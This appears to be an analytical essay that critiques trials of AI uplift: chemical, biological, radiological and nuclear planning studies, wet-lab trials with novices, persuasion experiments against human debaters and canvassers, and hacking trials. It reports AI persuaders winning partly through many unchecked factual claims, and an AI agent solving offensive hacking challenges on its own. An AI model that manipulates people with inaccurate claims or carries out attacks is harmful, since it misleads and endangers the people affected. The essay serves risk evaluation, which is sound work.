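Amazon's scoring rules also avoided two of OpenAI's difficulties. Experts judged each step as if all earlier steps had succeeded, so an early mistake did not lower the scores for later steps. The rules also barred experts from marking down a short answer that covered the necessary steps, which reduces the reward for length.

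Uplift counted as "material" only if, on at least one measure, both generative uplift (in making a plan) and revisionist uplift (in revising one) were significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and each amounted to at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans but not the technical parts, and the biological and nuclear scenarios showed no material uplift. The written results for the radiological scenario mostly describe gains in making a plan and don't identify the measure that also passed on revision.

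There were further criteria, shown here with the material-uplift verdict:

| Scenario | Material uplift | Share of expert-level ratings | Rated chance of delivering the weapon | Level that counts as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The expert-level ratings describe the quality of the model's instruction. Every scenario passed Amazon's threshold of 10%, so this criterion did not distinguish between them, and Amazon's researchers now call such instruction a baseline capability. Showing that a model has this capability does not establish uplift. In the chemical scenario, 69% of the experts' ratings were at expert level or above, yet people with the model did not write technically better plans.

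The thresholds in the last column come from past plots. For example, plotters actually used the material in 3 of 42 known radiological plots, so the threshold is 7%. Oddly, this makes the threshold lower, and easier for a model to pass, for types of weapon with which real plotters have failed more often. The criterion also covers only plans written with the model, so plans written without it might have passed too.

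### How the rule trades false alarms for misses

Amazon's main rule combines several conditions, each of which sounds reasonable. A numerical example makes their combined effect easier to see. Suppose there are 20 independent measures, each on a scale with a range of 10 points, and scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points. Changes between first and second drafts have the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the groups are the size of Amazon's, that ordinary tests replace its rank-based ones, and that the two comparisons are independent.

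If the model is useless, a researcher who tested generative uplift alone, without correction, would find an apparent benefit on at least one measure about 40% of the time. Requiring revisionist uplift on the same measure cuts this to about 1%. Adding the Bonferroni correction cuts it to about 1 in 30,000. On these assumptions the correction is hardly needed, since the demand for two significant results has already done most of the work. (These figures leave out the 10% condition, which would lower all three.)

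Misses go the other way. This is the chance of detecting a true gain on a single measure, when the model improves both new and revised plans by the same amount:

| True gain | One uncorrected test of generative uplift | Amazon's full rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 54% | 3% |
| 1 point | 78% | 19% |
| 1.5 points | 98% | 82% |

A gain of 1 point is exactly 10% of the scale, the amount Amazon calls material. If a model gave that much help on one measure, the rule would miss it about four times in five.

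The rule is more likely to catch a model that helps with everything, because passing on any one measure is enough. With a 1-point gain on all 20 measures, the chance that at least one passes is about 99% if the measures are independent. Real measures are correlated, since a good plan tends to be good throughout, so the true figure would be lower. The rule is still much better at catching broad help than help with a single step, which is worrying if that step is the one that was stopping people.

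There is still a modest reason to keep the correction, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group had four more hours and a night to think, and most people's second drafts would improve with that much extra time whatever tools they had. So what Amazon calls revisionist uplift is not strictly uplift, because it does not compare people with and without AI at the same stage. If second drafts nearly always improve enough to pass, a useless model has to pass only the generative uplift test by chance. The false-alarm rate is then about 6% without the correction and about 2.5% with it, even with the 10% condition in force. Bringing the control group back for a second day with the internet alone would have fixed this, but it would have required another session for about 180 people.

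The 10% condition causes a separate problem when the measure is a probability. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average chance of about 7% of delivering the weapon and 2.6% of causing the intended casualties. Both figures are below 10%, so neither measure could have met the rule even if plans written without the model had scored zero, which would have made the uplift ratio infinite. A rule for rare, catastrophic outcomes should probably include a condition on the ratio, or at least require a smaller absolute gain.

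Amazon did not necessarily miss a dangerous effect in biology. The measures for individual steps could show an effect more easily, and Amazon reports that biology had the least uplift of the four domains. But "below the threshold" is a weak finding when the rule is this hard to trigger. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at the radiological problem, retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This also shows less than an equivalence test would, because a model could keep a meaningful part of its uplift without triggering the rule.

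The rule puts avoiding false alarms ahead of detecting real uplift, which is the wrong priority for a trigger for new safeguards. It would suit a researcher who wants to be almost certain before publishing a claim that AI gives uplift. A developer deciding whether to look harder at a model could drop the correction, keep the requirement for two comparisons once the second has a proper control group, and publish the intervals.

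### A rated plan is not an executed one

Nobody carried out any of the plans in these four trials, and nobody could have been allowed to. The scores are predictions that no outcome will ever check. Amazon's data give an idea of how far apart such predictions can be, because its technical and security experts answered the same questions about each plan as a whole:

| Average rating of model-assisted plans | Technical experts | Security experts |
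|---|---|---|
| Biological: chance of delivering the weapon | 7% | 25% |
| Biological: chance of the intended casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological: chance of delivering the weapon | 23% | 25% |
| Radiological: chance of the intended casualties | 21% | 21% |

The two panels differ by a factor of more than seven on biological casualties, presumably because each was better at seeing the obstacles in its own field. Comparisons between groups of participants are more trustworthy than the percentages, since an overly optimistic panel will overrate everyone's plans. But an expert who cannot tell which mistakes would make a plan fail may also reward the wrong improvements.

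Even a perfectly accurate rating would measure only the quality of the plan. Mouton and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng's point that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information its participants could find with an ordinary search. Because biological attacks have remained rare, it suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and expertise. If so, a model could improve every plan in a trial but barely change the number of people able to carry one out.

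Plan scores can also understate how much a model helps. Participants can't correct mistakes in a written plan after the deadline, whereas someone working in a lab can find out that a step has failed and ask the model why. This help might matter more than anything the model contributed to the first draft, but a trial that ends when participants hand in their plans doesn't measure it.

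## Trials in a working biology laboratory

Planning trials don't include practical work. A few researchers have therefore put beginners in a real laboratory, giving some a language model and the internet and others only the internet. Participants do a proxy task, a safe substitute for a dangerous one, and researchers use instruments to check what they produce. These trials take months to prepare, and most of the public ones have had ten participants or fewer.

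### Two pilots

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with a version of Claude. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for the model to improve results. With eight people, the pilot could also have missed even a sizeable effect.

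The more useful finding was that a lack of tacit knowledge didn't stop participants in the control group, at least on easy tasks. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words, such as knowing from the look of a sample that it is time for the next step. Many people had assumed that lacking it would stop most novices. Anthropic then helped to pay for a much larger trial with harder tasks.

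*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from December 2025, reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five of them, picked at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least this favourable to AI if the model were useless:

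| Measure | With o1 | Internet only | Chance if the model is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| An instrument confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

Quoting only the first row would make it seem that o1 tripled the success rate, but in the last row the groups differ by one person. Staff also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so both groups' success rates are probably higher than novices would have achieved alone.

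### Should these trials test for an effect at all?

The Los Alamos team didn't claim to have measured uplift, and they doubt that studies like theirs should try to establish it with a significance test. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record which mistakes participants make at each stage and how participants use the model, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers.

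In an earlier version of the pilot, volunteers used a ChatGPT that could see and speak. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 and text seemed to solve this, though some people then complained that the long answers slowed the work down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that such a confident mistake can waste hours at the bench and lead a novice to improvise unsafely. A question set would be unlikely to reveal it. The Los Alamos team also saw a possible safeguard in having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

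Observations like these are useful, but they can't replace an estimate of the effect. They show that a model misled people about buttons and helped them with calculations, but not whether it helped on balance. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know roughly how large the benefit is and how large it could plausibly be. The Los Alamos team wrote that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such studies, yet developers do make decisions of this kind. Anthropic, for example, put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

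Differences between people are also a poor reason to give up on measurement. They are the reason for randomising and for recruiting more people.

The Los Alamos team suggested that the group with AI should have about 1/q people, where q is the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker with a q of 1%, that means 100 people, which the team thought would be enough to notice uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. I find this hard to follow, because an attacker's persistence does not determine how rare success is. Even if both are 1%, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Without a control group of similar size, nobody could tell whether the model had caused a success.

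Their advice to choose a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish is also risky. Such a task would have helped Anthropic's pilot, but a task can be so hard that hardly anyone finishes it even with AI, as happened in the next trial.

The two approaches are compatible, and the Los Alamos team would welcome a few large trials that show where uplift occurs, followed by cheaper tests based on those trials. *Press the Red Button, Dave* also calls for larger laboratory studies that measure more than success or failure.

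### Active Site's trial

The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates in scientific subjects, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

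Participants had five tasks. They first practised handling small volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting). The three core tasks came next: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The core tasks resemble the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the team kept them biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

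Staff provided a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The treatment arm could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. For the control arm, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the laptops and the network. Neither arm could use email or messaging, or post on forums, so nobody could ask a human expert. All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models before randomisation. In the exit survey, four of the 76 controls admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

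Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples under code names and shuffled those from different arms together before anyone measured them. The analysts were also blinded, which mattered because the team made two late changes. It lowered the standard for success in virus production because the original standard had proved unrealistic with the materials supplied, and it replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test because so few participants had succeeded. The team made both changes before it knew who had used AI, so it could not have chosen them to favour one arm.

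The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The preregistered plan and the blinding protect against bias better than that assurance does.

### The results

The primary endpoint was finishing all three core tasks:

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
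|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the most important endpoint. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, so one or two more in either arm would have noticeably changed the comparison.

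Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisation's plain-language account, explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success on each task. This calculation assumes that success on one task is independent of success on another. Multiplying the three rates in the control arm gives an expected completion rate of about 1%, or one person, but five people finished. A few capable participants evidently did well at everything, and a trial of this size has few such people to divide between its arms.

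In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production, compared with nine in the control arm. Only four of those 14 also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine controls.

Cell culture provides the best evidence of a benefit. The difference of 13.6 percentage points has a p-value of 0.059 in a one-sided test for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. However, cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, reasoning that each outcome reflects a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither result meets that threshold.

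They also report that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with a p-value of 0.02. That average counts everyone who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole trial, so part of the six-day difference just reflects the higher success rate among people with AI. Their statement that AI "did improve cell culture performance" is probably true, but it is firmer than the evidence supports.

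### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also split the four later tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22, the exception being the final step of cloning. (Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17, apparently counting the steps differently.)

The 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Only someone who has passed the third step can pass the fourth, so an arm that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. The first step of each task was to report having started it, and a chatbot may encourage people to start.

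A better summary is an ordinal regression, which estimates a single odds ratio for getting further in each task. Across the four tasks, the probability that AI helped people progress at all ranged from 81% to 96%. Together, these results are fairly good evidence of some benefit, though not of a large one, and the benefit may not translate into finished work. The researchers had named milestones in advance, and the one for virus production shows no benefit, since 13% of each arm reached it.

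### Two intervals that both end at 2.62

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It allows for differences in skill between participants and assumes that the effects of AI on the various tasks are related, so a task with few successes can borrow information from the others. They chose the model after the trial, by comparing how well four candidates predicted left-out data. It gives the last two rows here:

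| Quantity | Uplift ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Finishing the core tasks, as modelled | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Succeeding at one typical task of this kind, as modelled | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first and third intervals are easy to confuse because they happen to share an upper bound. The first is a confidence interval for finishing the whole core sequence, the primary endpoint, and is based on nine successes. The third is a credible interval for a single new task similar to the five in the trial.

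An upper limit on how much AI helps with one task is not an upper limit on how much it helps with a series of tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. If it multiplied the chance by 2.62 on each task, the combined figure would be 18. In this trial, the modelled estimate for the sequence is lower than the one for a typical task, but the 2.62 for a typical task is still not a general limit on uplift across a workflow.

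The observed ratio of 0.79 becomes 1.32 in the statistical model because the model also uses results from tasks where the AI arm did better. This is reasonable if AI helps with most laboratory tasks by similar amounts. The cloning result is a reason to doubt that it does, and five tasks are too few to show how much the effect varies. The ratio of 1.42 is still the best available guess at how much mid-2025 AI models helped novices with a laboratory task, but the statistical model leaves about a one-in-seven chance of no benefit.

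### What the trial could have missed

The trial's planners expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The sample-size formula, with 1.64 and 1.28 in place of 1.96 and 0.84, gives about 75 people per arm, which is what they recruited.

The forecasters expected 53% of controls to succeed at cell culture, close to the actual 55%. Their forecasts for the other two core tasks were much too high. They expected 58.5% to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did.

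The forecast of 18.8% and 40.4% implies an uplift ratio of slightly more than 2. Starting from the observed 6.6%, the same test needs far more people to detect a doubling:

| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 13.2% | 350 |
| Tripling | 19.8% | 110 |
| Fivefold increase | 33% | 37 |

So the trial was less than a quarter of the size needed to detect a doubling reliably, but twice the size needed to detect a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues got a similar answer using odds ratios. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12% with AI) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%).

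The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If the true success rates were 2% without AI and 10% with it, which average to about 6%, the overall rate in the trial, then less than one trial in a hundred would have fewer people finish in the AI arm than in the control arm, as happened here. If the true rates were 4% and 8%, this would happen in about one trial in ten. The confidence interval, which reaches 2.62, also includes a doubling.

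The 95% interval for the risk difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This could reasonably reassure a developer whose smallest effect of concern was 10 points, but not one worried about 5 points, because the interval includes increases of that size.

This trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A trial with 350 people per arm would cost almost $9 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of people. An easier sequence of tasks would be cheaper to test, but less relevant to the work an attacker would have to do.

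### Objections to the trial

Much of the criticism concerns who took part. Biologists with some training may benefit from AI sooner than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, a model could be dangerous when used by skilled people well before any trial with novices found an effect, and some past attackers have been trained scientists. However, there are far more novices than biologists, so a small benefit to each novice could matter.

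The METR post concedes that the trial tested only one scenario, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Its author wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These will be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. The author helped to run the Active Site trial, so this reply is not an independent assessment.

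The trial itself provides little evidence about how experience changes the effect of AI. In cell culture, the best estimate was that AI helped people with more biology experience slightly less, but the interval also included the possibility that it helped them more, and all the participants were near-beginners.

Experts vary so much in skill that two small groups of them might differ a lot even without AI. Some critics therefore propose that each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If a person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of r, this design needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as one with two separate groups. With an r of 0.7, 15 experts would be as informative as 100 split into two groups.

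The drawback is that experts who use AI first may do better on the second task, without AI, because of what they learned from it, which shrinks the measured uplift. Randomising the order evens out the benefits of practice, but it doesn't remove this bias. The design suits short tasks that have little in common better than months of related laboratory work.

Participants got access to GPT-5 in the final weeks of the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only a few days before the end. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the laboratory evidence is more than a year behind the models people now use. Active Site calls its result a snapshot and intends to repeat the work.

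METR's post suggests running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. The author thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run the trials, not money, since the $1.9 million cost is comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark. But the plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a risk. They can do that with a closed model but not with one whose weights are already public, as the post acknowledges in more general terms.

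The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask whether a sample looks right. Some hardly used the models. The four-hour training course was general, and critics would have preferred training in how to use AI for laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have gained more. They also found that people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, which they take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak, because the results are also compatible with a strong link. The odds of success rose by an estimated factor of 1.39 for each standard deviation increase in use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who were struggling may also have asked the models more questions,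 which would hide any benefit.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they never had to join the stages into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. These conditions applied to both arms, so their effect on the success rates is clearer than their effect on the difference between the arms. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, which seems right to me, because a determined person who practised with newer models for a year might gain much more than the average volunteer did.

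The trial was still informative because it measured the control arm's success rate, which had previously been a guess. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters had overestimated both that rate and the benefit of AI.

### Why AI helped more on question sets

The question-set study's estimate of 4.16 and the laboratory's 1.42 are closer than they look. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, equivalent to a ratio of success rates of about 3.5. The ratio also could not rise as far on some of the laboratory tasks. Novices without AI got about 5% of the questions right, but 55% of controls succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio for that task could not exceed 1.8.

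That can't account for the whole gap, since the other core tasks had low success rates too. The two studies also involved different tasks. Copying out a good answer was enough on the question sets, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and then carry out the advice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that benchmarks in general, including those designed to test practical laboratory skills, almost always leave out many of the complications of real work.

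Controls in the laboratory also had better alternatives to AI. They had up to 156 hours to learn, and could watch videos of someone else doing the work. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues found that over eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. However, time alone may not close the gap between the arms. On the question sets, Scale AI found that the advantage of AI often grew as people spent longer on a task, although over hours rather than weeks.

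The results for the separate tasks don't fit very well with the popular explanation that AI supplies the knowledge but novices lack the manual skill. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye. There was no sign that AI helped people complete cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in analysing DNA sequences and picking the right materials, both of which can be done at a computer. The models often got these steps wrong, even though Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their high scores on cloning questions. People with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner than the controls did, but they were only about as likely to ask for the correct ones.

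## Trials of persuasion and hacking

Active Site's laboratory trial was slow and expensive, and hardly anyone finished its core tasks. Persuasion is much easier to study. A conversation takes a few minutes, every participant can report what they think afterwards, and researchers can test persuasion itself instead of a safe substitute. Hacking falls in between. People can attack practice systems without harming anyone, and a computer can check whether they got in, but few people succeed at the harder tasks.

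### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reported four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, or with a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The persuasion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the policy again.

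The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. They chose the policies by vote and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best persuader could win £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

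The table gives the shift each group caused, compared with the non-political chat, and how much further the AI models moved people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's advantage (95% interval) | AI shift ÷ human shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 2.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 1.8 |
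| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 1.4 |

These are points on the agreement scale, so a shift of 13 points doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. The ratio of the AI's effect to the humans' depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. This table could produce headlines that AI is "nearly three times as persuasive as people" or "40% more persuasive than people".

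Dropout rates differed between groups in the first two experiments, but the AI models stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out. Some earlier studies also found AI models more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

The finding is about text conversations with strangers, and the conditions favoured AI in one respect, since everyone had to type. Canvassers may be better at talking to people in person, and none of the persuaders could paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

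### What would have happened without the AI?

In the biology trials, the person using the model was the possible attacker, whose alternative was a search engine. In a persuasion trial, the person chatting with the model is the target, and the would-be attacker is a campaign or a fraudster. Without AI, the attacker would send a canvasser, hire people to type messages or post the same advertisement to everyone. Giving the target a search engine would show how people change their minds when they look things up, rather than how much AI helps the attacker.

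The right comparison therefore depends on what the AI replaces. Its effect on each person is about 6 points if it replaces a professional canvasser, and about 13 points, measured against the non-political chat, if it reaches somebody whom no campaign would otherwise have contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how often each case occurs.

A third possibility is that AI replaces a static message, such as a leaflet or an advertisement. None of the four experiments included a group that read one. This omission matters because a campaign can cheaply send a fixed message to a million people, and a chatbot has to outperform that message as well as the canvasser.

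### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, about £36 per donor. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6.

In the June preprint, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the control group (95% interval 0.0 to 12.8), and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more (11.3 to 23.1). The difference between the AI and the canvasser was 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). In a later revision, it is 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1).

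Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers in June (17.2 / 6.4 = 2.7). The difference in pence is much more reliable than this ratio, because the canvassers' own effect could have been close to zero. The 95% interval for the ratio, calculated from the published intervals, starts at about 1.6 and has practically no upper limit.

"Three times as effective" also refers to the increase in donations over the control group, not the total amount given. If the control group had given 40 pence on average (an invented figure), people would have given about 46 pence after talking to a canvasser and 57 pence after talking to the AI, only about 1.2 times as much.

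The preprint's revised version adds a follow-up survey from September 2026, between four and a half and ten months after the typical conversation, depending on the experiment. The effects on attitudes had faded substantially, whether the persuader was human or AI, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on people offered a new £1 bonus. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do on the day, but much weaker evidence that it can change an election months later. AI could still do a lot of damage in a scam that needs only one payment.

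### What a large sample buys

Each group of human persuaders had roughly 1,000 conversations, so the intervals in the table extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimates. A comparison this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2 points. With the laboratory trial's 153 people, the interval would have extended at least 5 points either side, and the AI's 4.6-point advantage over the debaters would not have been statistically significant.

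Samples this large are unusual. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median sample of 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000. The main reason is cost. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people they tried to persuade about £12 an hour, whereas the laboratory trial cost more than $12,000 per participant.

The outcome measure also makes effects easier to detect in persuasion trials. Nearly every participant gives a rating, and adjusting for the rating they gave before the conversation removes much of the variation between people.

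The 18 canvassers in the donation experiment had 1,020 conversations, or about 57 each, which raises the same concern as ten novices giving 400 answers. The analysis allowed for differences between persuaders, and in the first two experiments those differences were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within a group. Little information was therefore lost by having each persuader hold many conversations. But all the canvassers in the donation experiment came from one firm, and more conversations wouldn't show whether another firm's canvassers would do better.

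### Cost and scale

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI did better. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, and the interval (−1.7 to +1.6) excludes an advantage of more than 2 points for either side, which is good evidence that the two were about equally persuasive.

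The slowed-down AI made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and groups that made more of them were more persuasive. The number of claims may well explain the advantage, but the experiment changed speed and length together and didn't vary the number of claims separately. The claims didn't have to be true, and their accuracy varied widely between models.

Someone could conclude that an AI model held to human speed adds no risk. That would be right only if it cost as much as a human and could hold only one conversation at a time. The total effect of a campaign is roughly

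number of conversations × average effect of each conversation,

and AI can increase the first term even if it leaves the second unchanged. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned in the experiments, a ten-minute conversation costs about £23. Suppose an AI conversation costs 20 pence, which is an invented figure. With £10,000, a campaign could buy about 430 conversations with canvassers or 50,000 with the AI. The uplift ratio per conversation is 1, but the ratio per pound is more than 100. Even if canvassers cost only £15 an hour, it would be about 12.

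A report on persuasion should give the cost of each conversation as well as its effect. For a scam that tries to reach everyone in a country, the cost may matter more than the effect.

These calculations assume that 50,000 people are willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to hold people's attention for 15 minutes outside a paid survey, and that platforms may stop automated accounts from reaching people. Saving money on canvassers does little for a campaign that can't find more people to listen. A trial in which everyone has agreed to take part can't measure how many people a campaign could get to listen.

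### People hacking with and without AI

There have been few controlled trials of hacking. In an early one, run by Meta in 2024, 62 volunteers tried hacking challenges with and without the company's Llama 3 model. Meta reported no significant uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues count Meta's work among the studies with inadequate samples.

RAND ran the most relevant trial since then for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned half of 157 participants to have access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half to work without them. The participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three practice attacks from start to finish.

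The differences in completion were generally not significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5 points. Almost everybody failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those tasks were unlikely to reveal a difference.

An effect of 18 points would be large if real. If half the participants were novices and about four in ten of them succeeded, the 95% interval would run from slightly below zero to almost 40 points. The gap between 18 and 5 points is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help novices most, and they rightly call the evidence for this limited.

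They also report that novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though this wasn't significant either. The comparison also covers only people who finished, so if AI lets weaker people finish, their slow times may hide an increase in speed.

AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, people with AI got further in most tasks but didn't finish more of them. Refusals also held people back. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards rather than their full capabilities.

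A smaller trial tested whether AI helps people work out what a program does without its source code, a skill that both attackers and defenders need. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, with AI assistance for one of them, chosen at random. Participants explained each program in writing, and two researchers marked the explanations out of eight. Novices scored about 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without, a 98% improvement when calculated from unrounded figures (p = 0.03). Experts showed no significant change.

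Basque and colleagues conclude that novices with AI matched the experts, but they base this on finding no significant difference, which is weak evidence with groups this small. The marking may also have favoured AI, because two or three of the eight points were for naming standard algorithms in the program, and one of the AI features identified those algorithms. A novice could earn these points by copying the answer. The models were also older than RAND's, from the time of GPT-4o.

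The contest organiser Hack The Box reported the opposite pattern, with experienced teams gaining much more from AI than beginners. It compared 120 teams using AI with 958 human-only teams, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But teams apparently chose whether to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, despite the much larger sample.

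### When the model works alone

RAND's result was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, on the same challenges. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no specialist knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the original trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot.

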